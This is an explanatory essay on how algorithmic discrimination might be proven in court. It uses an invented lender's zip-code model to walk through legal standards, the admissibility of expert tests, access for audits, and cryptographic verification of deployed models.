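| Element | Fact it turns on | Evidence that bears on it | What stays open |
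|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Whether the rule sorts people by a protected attribute | List of inputs; swaps of internal values | Whether an attribute the model infers counts |
| But-for causation | Whether the decision changes if only the attribute changes | Paired inputs | What to hold fixed |
| Intent | Why people chose or kept the model | Messages, dated test reports, rejected versions | Whether they wanted the harm or only knew of it |
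| Rational link | Whether the feature could conceivably serve a legitimate aim | Hardly any needed | Whether hostility explains the rule better |
| Business necessity | Whether the scores predict what the business needs | Validation against outcomes | How strong a link is enough |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Whether another practice works as well with a smaller gap | Retrained or edited models; new inputs | What "as well" means, and at what cost |
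| Reasons owed to the applicant | Which factors led to this decision | Paired inputs on the applicant's own file; importance scores | Which of several true reasons to give |

### A lender's file

An invented lender's model receives only each applicant's zip code and income. It gives 50 points for living in North and 50 for a high income, and approves anyone with at least 50, so it refuses only low-income applicants in South. As in the invented town, 80% of white applicants live in North, 80% of Black applicants live in South, and half of each group in each zip code has a high income.

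The lender tested the model on 4,000 applicants, 2,000 white and 2,000 Black, and lent to all of them, so it knows who repaid. A repaid loan earns $500 and a default costs $2,000, so lending is profitable if more than 80% of borrowers repay.

| Applicants | Number | Repaid | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, either zip code | 2,000 | 95% | Approve |
| Low income, North | 1,000 | 85% | Approve |
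| Low income, South | 1,000 | 75% | Refuse |

The model would approve 90% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, and earn $875,000.

### Race, zip code and but-for causes

The lender's rule does not classify by race on its face, because race is not an input. A paired-input test leads to the same conclusion, since changing an applicant's race alters nothing the model receives and so changes no decision. Changing the zip code reverses the decision for all 2,000 applicants with low incomes. Zip code and low income are each a but-for cause of every refusal, because changing either one alone would have led to approval.

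Paired inputs suit the causation element because the legal test already describes the experiment. If a language model rejects a candidate's résumé, she could run the same résumé through it under another name. If the decision changes every time she does this, she has better evidence of causation than anyone could get about a human manager, who can't come to the same résumé fresh a second time.

She would have to test the employer's version of the model with the employer's prompt, because Karvonen and Marks found that a more detailed prompt can be enough to widen a racial gap. She would also have to persuade the judge that she had held the right things fixed, and the justices disagreed about what to hold fixed in *Bostock* and *Skrmetti*. Julian Nyarko, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law*, recommends controlled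 audits to detect when a model treats similar people differently, but says they don't settle what fairness should mean.

Internal tests help most when behaviour alone is ambiguous, as with Datta and colleagues' two programs that always give the same answers. If swapping an intermediate value shows that a model infers a person's race and uses it in its decision, a plaintiff could argue that the model classifies by race. Courts have not settled whether it does.

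Proof that a model uses a protected attribute may not be enough to win either. In *State v. Loomis*, a defendant objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a program that scores the risk of reoffending and takes sex into account, in sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that including sex made the scores more accurate. *Beyond Intent*, a student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that Loomis relied on his right to due process. An equal-protection claim would have raised the question of heightened scrutiny.

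### Intent belongs to people

A neural network's activations cannot show a discriminatory purpose, because the legally relevant purposes are those of the people who built, bought or kept the model. *Beyond Intent* suggests that a designer's choice of training data and of the quantity to optimize can reveal intent. It adds that designers of complex systems may not be responsible for exactly how their tools work and may be unable to explain them.

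Tests can still be evidence of what someone knew. If the lender's analysts reported before launch that zip code produced a 30-point racial gap, their report is evidence that the lender knew about the gap, but the same finding by an expert hired for the lawsuit would not be.

Under *Feeney*, knowing that a decision will harm a group is not enough to make it intentional discrimination. A manager who read the report and launched the model anyway to avoid a delay acted "in spite of" the harm, while one who had asked for an input that would keep Black applicants out acted "because of" it. Both would have launched the same model, so no test of the model could distinguish them. Venable reports that the CFPB now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination. For a model like this one, the agency would have to find that evidence in messages and meeting notes.

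*Feeney* also allows a challenge without proof of motive, if a neutral rule is an "obvious pretext" for a racial one. Statistics can help show pretext, but the rule's effects must match racial lines very closely. Nearly all the veterans in *Feeney* were men, and the Court still found no pretext, partly because the rule disadvantaged so many men who weren't veterans. The lender's model refuses 800 Black applicants and 200 white ones, which is a looser match.

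*Beyond Intent* proposes a test for sentencing software that is easier for challengers to meet. Judges would infer discriminatory purpose from a large racial effect plus some further fact, as they already do when a jury selection system excludes a group and is open to abuse. Under that test, an outside audit could supply much of the proof. But the Supreme Court has been moving the other way, as *Callais* and *Milligan* show.

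### Does the feature serve the aim?

A sparse autoencoder might isolate a direction in a model's activations that somebody labels "financial stability", and steering might show that approvals depend on it. Neither finding shows that the direction predicts repayment. The lender can learn that only by comparing the model's scores with whether borrowers later repaid. No experiment on the model can settle whether the lender should be predicting repayment at all, because that depends on the lender's aims.

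Rational-basis review doesn't even require the comparison with outcomes, because a judge only has to think of a reason. The lender has far more than that, since low-income applicants in North repaid 10 percentage points more often than those in South, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

The lender would present the same comparison as evidence of business necessity. It should also check whether zip code predicts repayment among people of the same race. In this file it does, by 10 points among both white and Black applicants, so zip code is not merely a proxy for race. Using zip code raises profits from $750,000 to $875,000. That increase probably helps the business "in a significant way", as *Wards Cove* required, and it easily satisfies the Office of Legal Counsel's weaker test.

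Few lenders would have such complete evidence. A lender that had always refused people with low incomes in South would have no record of how often they repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The lender would have to estimate the missing outcomes or approve some of these applicants as an experiment.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Developers can often train several models that predict equally well but make different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose two equally accurate models each wrongly refuse 20 of 200 loan applicants who would have repaid. Of the 20 people the first model wrongly refuses, 18 are Black and 2 are white, while the second model wrongly refuses 10 of each.

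Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that less discriminatory alternatives almost always exist, so a company can hardly call its model "necessary" if it never looked for one. They would require the company to show that it made a reasonable search. Some federal courts in the early 1970s similarly required employers to prove that no acceptable alternative existed. But in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court treated showing an alternative as the plaintiff's job, and the 1991 Act did the same. Black and colleagues believe judges could still treat the search as part of the employer's burden. That would be difficult if "necessary" means only "useful", as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it.

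Their main practical example is Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs and different training settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps. It counted an alternative as equally good if its performance was within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's. Upstart rejected this approach, objecting that the alternative would make its models too inaccurate.

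A weakness of the monitor's standard is that a smaller sample widens the margin, so more models count as equal. A claimant could therefore benefit simply from having less data.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives a further reason not to rely on measured performance alone. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and every future applicant. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no racial gap among new applicants, but no lender could use it. The paper proposes that courts ask whether an alternative can reasonably be *projected* to be at least as accurate, with a significantly smaller gap. For two models of the same type, a comparison on representative data is usually enough, but a complex model that beats a simple one on old data may only have memorized that data.

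A lender may also learn, after a year of real applicants, that a model it rejected has a smaller gap than the one it chose, even though the two looked the same before launch. That is a good reason to switch, but poor evidence that the lender did anything wrong. Laufer and colleagues simulated a search on US income data by training 100 random forests on different random samples, then picking the one with the smallest gap on separate data. This reduced the gap on fresh data by about 1 percentage point on average, with no loss of accuracy. But the search picked the model with the smallest gap on fresh data only 37% of the time, so an honest developer will often have rejected a less discriminatory model without knowing it. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the search produced no reliable reduction.

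Laufer and colleagues prove that when groups repay at different rates, accuracy and equal approval rates must conflict only above a certain level of accuracy. A company whose model is below that level can't correctly claim that accuracy makes a racial gap unavoidable. In the lender's file, the level is high. A perfect model would approve only the applicants who repay, who are 89% of white applicants and 86% of Black applicants, and would earn $1,750,000. Equalizing the rates would mean refusing 60 white applicants who would have repaid, at a cost of $30,000. The conflict is therefore unavoidable only for models that earn more than $1,720,000, and the lender's model earns about half that. The proof doesn't provide a way to find a better model.

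### When to stop searching

A company could go on training models forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that it stop after model number τ if

b · E[U_τ − U_{τ+1}] ≤ c

where U is the gap of the best model so far, E[U_τ − U_{τ+1}] is the reduction to expect from training one more, b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit, and c is the cost of training. If training costs $200 and the company values each percentage point at $10,000, it should stop when the next model is likely to reduce the gap by less than 0.02 points. The company can't know the expected reduction, but their method calculates an upper limit on it from the models already trained. The company could show that limit to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about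 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than 10.

The certificate covers only the training procedure the company repeated. With two yes-or-no inputs and this much data, the lender would get nearly the same rule every time, so it could soon prove that more retraining was pointless. It would have to change the inputs to do better.

| Model | Earnings | Approval rates, white and Black |
|---|---|---|
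| Zip code and income | $875,000 | 90% and 60% |
| Income alone | $750,000 | 50% and 50% |
| Income and rent record | $1,000,000, minus the cost of the records | 82.5% and 67.5% |

Removing zip code closes the whole gap, which shows that zip code caused it. But removing it also costs the lender $125,000, so the income model is not an equally effective alternative.

The rent record is more promising. Half of the applicants with low incomes have always paid their rent on time, and 90% of that half repay their loans, compared with 70% of the others. These rates are the same in both zip codes. Zip code predicted repayment only because 75% of low-income applicants in North have a clean record, compared with 25% in South. A model that approves applicants with high incomes or clean records earns more and halves the racial gap.

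Even here, somebody could dispute that the new model works as well. It makes the right decision for 77.5% of applicants, up from 75%, but for white applicants the figure falls from 84% to 82%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines an alternative as a model that does at least as well within each group. The rent-record model fails that definition if performance means the share of correct decisions, but meets it if performance means profit, because it earns more from both groups. The court would therefore have to choose the measure first. The same paper offers a statistical test of the hypothesis that no alternative exists. Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence for the plaintiff, but failing to reject it doesn't establish that there is no alternative, because the sample may have been too small.

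Plaintiffs also need a way to search for an alternative model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward methods require the company's trained model or much of its training data, and that other methods generally work only on simple inputs. An edited model, such as one of Karvonen and Marks's résumé screeners, could also serve as the alternative, but only if someone first validated its choices against job performance.

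### What must a rejected applicant learn?

A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that gives the specific principal reasons or tells her that she can ask for them. Stating that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. Federal law gives rejected job applicants no general right to such reasons.

The official commentary on the credit rule suggests two ways to pick the reasons. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. These two reference groups can yield different reasons, just as changing the reference group changed the Shapley values in the section on outside tests. For a low-income applicant in South, income and address each fall short by 25 points with either method, so the notice should list both.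 A notice that mentioned only her income would be true but would omit the factor most likely to make her suspect discrimination. The lender must name a factor even if its connection to credit is not obvious, but it doesn't have to explain how the factor counted against her.

European law goes further. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A complex formula or a description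 of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. That is a paired-input test on one person's file. The lender could truthfully tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with the same income and an address in North, or that she would have got it with a higher income. A company that chooses which change to report can therefore still steer her away from a claim.

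The right covers credit agencies as well as lenders. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court ruled in an earlier case that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. If an agency objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see.

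Both kinds of explanation concern one person, so she could not learn from either that the model refuses 40% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones. She would need to know this to bring a disparate-impact claim.

### Do algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that these tests can answer legal questions, at least when one group fares worse than another. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped 1.5 million women from suing together because their managers had made decisions in too many different ways. A model applies one rule to everyone, so plaintiffs can name it as the practice that harmed them. In *Mobley*, the judge described Workday's system as a "unified policy". Plaintiffs can then run the model on a large group of people and count the results. They can also test a modified version of the model,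 which is impossible with a manager's judgment.

Kim and Eisler blame the scarcity of successful cases on missing information. Applicants often don't know that software rejected them, and they can't see how others fared. Kim and Eisler would let testers send in invented applications, as civil-rights groups have long done to test landlords. They would also require companies to report outcomes by group and let regulators audit models.

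Swisher thinks the law is inadequate. Tests of intent don't work on an algorithm, which has no intent, and the court dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination. In disparate-impact cases, many inputs may combine to produce the gap, so a plaintiff can't single out one as the cause. Swisher would require companies to assess their models' categories before using them, and would put the burden of justification on any company whose model exceeds the ceiling on mutual information.

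Kim and Eisler have the better argument on disparate impact. Title VII lets a plaintiff challenge a model as a single practice, without blaming one input, when the parts of a process cannot be separated. Swisher's own examples include a 2023 ruling that let a disparate-impact claim proceed against State Farm over its claims-processing algorithms. Swisher is right about intent, though, and Kim and Eisler rely on disparate impact because it doesn't require proof of intent.

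Kim and Eisler go too far in calling algorithms always consistent. If 200 employers use one language model with 200 different prompts, the racial gap may vary so much that a court treats them as 200 separate practices. They also expect companies with opaque models to struggle to prove business necessity, but a company can carry out a validation study with only the model's scores and later outcomes, without understanding the model.

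Their case also assumes that the disparate impact doctrine will survive. Ralph Richard Banks, another professor Stanford Law School interviewed, says an executive order cannot abolish it. He expects the doctrine to become more important as AI makes intent and formal classification harder to apply, but the Supreme Court could still narrow it.

### Four verdicts on the lender

| Standard | Deciding fact | Likely result |
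|---|---|---|
| Rational-basis review | Applicants in North repay more often | The lender wins |
| Strict scrutiny | Race is not an input, and nobody chose zip code to exclude Black applicants | The standard doesn't apply |
| Title VII-style impact analysis | Rent records work better and halve the gap | Depends on the price of the records |
| European law | The lender can limit defaults without zip code | The applicant probably wins |

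The two constitutional standards would matter only if the lender were a public body. An email showing that an official had picked zip code to keep Black applicants out could then change the result, because strict scrutiny would apply and the lender would lose. The Supreme Court hasn't recognized better prediction as a compelling reason to use race, and the lender could have used the rent-record model to predict repayment with less harm.

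In an impact case, the applicant would first show that the Black approval rate is two-thirds of the white rate, below the four-fifths guideline, and use the removal test to show that zip code accounts for the whole difference. The lender would cite the 10-point difference in repayment, and the applicant would propose using rent records instead. Switching would raise earnings by $125,000 and require records for 2,000 people with low incomes, so the lender would break even or better if each record cost $62.50 or less. A lender that still refused to switch at that price would probably lose.

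At $70 a record, the lender would be $15,000 worse off. Black and colleagues cite *Robinson v. Lorillard*, an early appeals-court decision under which some extra administrative cost does not excuse keeping a discriminatory practice. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the lender would win if the cost were even reasonably debatable.

A mortgage lender would face a similar analysis, but a car loan applicant would first have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's 2026 rule.

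In Europe, the lender would have to show that using zip code was appropriate and necessary. Binkyte and colleagues recommend tracing how much of a gap passes through each feature, then asking which of those features can justify it. In their hiring example, a record of community service can justify a difference between groups, but a home address cannot. All 30 points of the lender's gap pass through the address. The lender could fairly reply that address predicted repayment within each racial group, so it was more than a proxy for race. Necessity would be harder to show, because the address adds no information once the lender knows an applicant's rent record.

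If rent records didn't exist, the lender's case would be stronger, but the court would still ask whether the harm was excessive. Of the 1,000 people the model refuses, 750 would have repaid, and 600 of those are Black.

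## Would a court or regulator accept the evidence?

The verdicts on the invented lender were based on the assumption that nobody disputed its figures. In a real case, each side would hire an expert to test the model, and before either expert testified to the jury, the judge would decide whether to allow the testimony.

### What must an expert show?

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (U.S. Code, *Rule 702*, 2023), the side that calls an expert in federal court must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably to the case. The words "more likely than not" were added in 2023. Before that, according to Judge Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), many courts had wrongly left these conditions for the jury to weigh.

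Judges assess reliability using the factors in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). They consider whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The official notes to Rule 702 add others, such as whether the expert ruled out obvious alternative explanations and whether there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. Under the notes, it also helps if the method grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit.

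The notes describe reliability as a lower standard than correctness, and a method can meet it even if only a recognized minority of scientists use it. Some states, including Illinois and New York, look mainly at general acceptance, which is a harder test for a new method.

### How the methods would fare

| Method | Is there a known error rate? | Are there agreed standards? |
|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | Yes, the expert can calculate it | Partly, from decades of tests on people |
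| Shapley values | No, because there is no true value to compare with | Not for the reference group |
| Probes | Yes for decoding a trait, no for reliance on it | Testing on new cases |
| Activation edits | Only where researchers planted the answer | Not for strength or placebo |

Paired inputs fit the checklist best, and courts already know the method from tests for discrimination by landlords. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue over false information about vacant flats.

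Judges also have a rough standard for whether a gap could be due to chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" as suspicious. The gap for the 1,000 invented résumé pairs in the section on outside tests was about two standard deviations, so the result would be borderline in court too.

An opponent would probably attack how the expert applied the test. The names in the test may signal class as well as race, or the expert may have tested last year's model without the employer's prompt. A judge could reasonably exclude a test of the wrong setup.

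The arithmetic behind a Shapley value is exact, but the value depends on the reference group, so two competent experts can report different values for the same applicant. A judge might admit the values as a description of how the inputs moved a score. But an expert who concluded from them alone that the lender had not discriminated would leave the kind of gap the notes warn about. Any explanation from a party with a stake in the case can mislead, even if every number in it is correct.

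A probe's error rate measures how often the probe decodes race incorrectly, not how often race changes a decision, so a judge should reject it as proof that the model relies on race. The error rate would be good evidence against a company that had told its customers the model contained no information about race.

Evidence from activation edits would be the hardest to get accepted. The obvious alternative explanation for a change in the model's output is that the edit disrupted the model, and an expert would have to rule that out with controls such as a random edit of the same size.

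Researchers could also measure the error rate of these edits by planting preferences in models and seeing whether other researchers find them. Arcuschin and colleagues did this for their outside test, which missed 15% of the planted preferences and produced no false positives. But the test had only 40 chances to produce one, so the true false positive rate could still be about 7%.

### The stalled rule on machine evidence

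Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. But a facial-recognition match can also reach the jury through a witness who only ran the software, and it is unclear whether the rule applies then. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules tried to resolve this by proposing Rule 707, which would hold such output to the same standards as an expert's opinion.

The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Furman reports that some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others replied that machine-generated evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated"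 was too broad.

In May 2026 the committee settled on a narrower draft, limited to artificial intelligence, but decided to consult technical experts before publishing it. In June its parent committee took no action either. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward shelving the project.

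The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate, because experts must already show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), he proposes treating what an AI "told" an ordinary witness as hearsay, like a remark by another person. The committee had considered the hearsay rule a poor fit, since the usual remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a model.

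The delay matters less in discrimination cases because, when an applicant challenges a rejection, the model's output is the event in dispute, and neither side has to offer it as a true statement about her. The delay would matter if an employer used the model's low score to prove that she was unqualified, or if a manager repeated a vendor's automated finding of no bias.

Under the draft's commentary, a judge should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the result can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. In the dispute over whether a model's owner must be able to explain it, the committee thus prefers an explanation, as Grimmelmann and Westreich do, but would accept good validation instead.

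### Two opaque scores in court

American courts have already dealt with people who wanted to challenge a score and could not see how a company had calculated it.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two lesser charges connected with a drive-by shooting. At sentencing, the judge mentioned that COMPAS had rated him a high risk. The company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the formula weighted his answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, and the score had not been the deciding factor. The court ordered that future reports carry warnings, including that no study had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

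The court accepted sex as an input because it improved accuracy, and also found that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. If Loomis's expert had been able to run the program, he could have changed "male" to "female" and measured how much Loomis's sex added to the score, but not how much the score influenced the judge.

A group of Houston teachers had more success in court. Their school district used software from the SAS Institute to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results, and dismissed teachers partly because of those estimates. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores. The district acknowledged that correcting one teacher's score would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

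In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge ruled that the district's use of scores to evaluate teachers was rational enough to pass the Constitution's lenient test. But he let the teachers go to trial on their claim that the district had denied them due process by giving them no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

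Both cases relied on the right to due process, which binds governments but not private employers. Neither court examined a neural network's activations. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the court has ruled on who may see the company's bias tests, but not on what the tests prove. Baker and Hobart (2025) wrote *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* for federal judges. They call the case law on AI limited and expect courts to examine each system and its use instead of simply relying on precedent.

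### Who can run which test?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. Three of them matter most here:

| Access | Who usually has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | The developer and the employer | Paired inputs, Shapley values |
| Weights and activations | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Probes, steering, concept erasure |
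| Training data and records of design and use | The developer and the employer, each in part | Validation, searches for alternative models, evidence of intent |

A rejected applicant usually has none of these. She could apply again under another name, but the employer might notice, and its website's terms may forbid fake applicants. A job site can close the accounts of researchers who break such terms to test it for discrimination, but in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge concluded that they do not commit a federal computer crime by doing so.

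Once she sues, she can ask to test the employer's system, and the judge will weigh the burden of testing against its likely benefit. Trade secrecy doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave a defendant's experts access to the source code of a DNA-analysis program, under an order to keep it confidential.

But the employer may not have the weights. Companies that rent a model over the internet only send it text and get text back, so the applicant would have to demand the weights from the developer, which would strongly oppose the demand.

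Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only outputs can miss rare failures and struggle to explain the ones they find. They suggest letting auditors run internal tests through a secure interface or on the company's premises, so that the weights never leave the company's control. Their case is strongest for failures that an auditor would not think to look for, and weaker for but-for causation, which anyone who can run the deployed model often enough can measure. An applicant who expects to get only one kind of access should therefore ask to run the employer's model with its actual prompt, even if that means giving up access to the weights.

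Regulators have more freedom than courts. In formal hearings, US agencies can consider evidence that Rule 702 would exclude, but their orders must still be supported by reliable and substantial evidence. The EEOC has to sue a private employer to force it to change, so its expert evidence must eventually meet Rule 702 too. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets market regulators demand the training data of high-risk systems, and the source code if other checks prove insufficient.

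### Making a test harder to dispute

An expert who runs 20 independent tests on an unbiased model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. A plaintiff could report only the false alarm, and an employer could report only the tests that found nothing. This selective reporting is easy to hide because federal procedure generally protects the work of experts who won't testify. To limit it, the two sides could agree on the names, the prompt, the number of pairs and the statistical test before anyone runs the model. The judge could also appoint a neutral expert.

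A second team should then be able to repeat the test. To make that possible, the company has to preserve the exact model, its settings and the inputs, which is difficult if a vendor updates or retires the model during a lawsuit that lasts years. The Houston case shows that handing over code may not be enough.

Even a careful audit covers only the model that the auditor received. A company can give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the model's file so that it can later show it deployed the same model. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters a single weight. It takes little work to compute, but it doesn't prove that the file produced a particular decision.

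A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a model with a given fingerprint turned a given input into a given output, without revealing the weights. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang presented zkLLM, a system that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving both answers in each of 1,000 résumé pairs would take up to 500 hours on one machine. Proving every decision of a large employer would be impractical.

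Random checks would take less time. The company could commit to a record of every decision, and the auditor could then pick at random which decisions the company had to prove. If the company had used a different model for 1% of its decisions, 300 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time and take at most 75 hours.

These proofs have other limits. They usually replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, and the rounding could change a borderline decision. The company also has to commit to its prompt and approval threshold, since changing either can change the outcome even if the weights stay the same. A proof covers only recorded decisions, so the auditor needs an independent list of applicants to check whether the company left any out.
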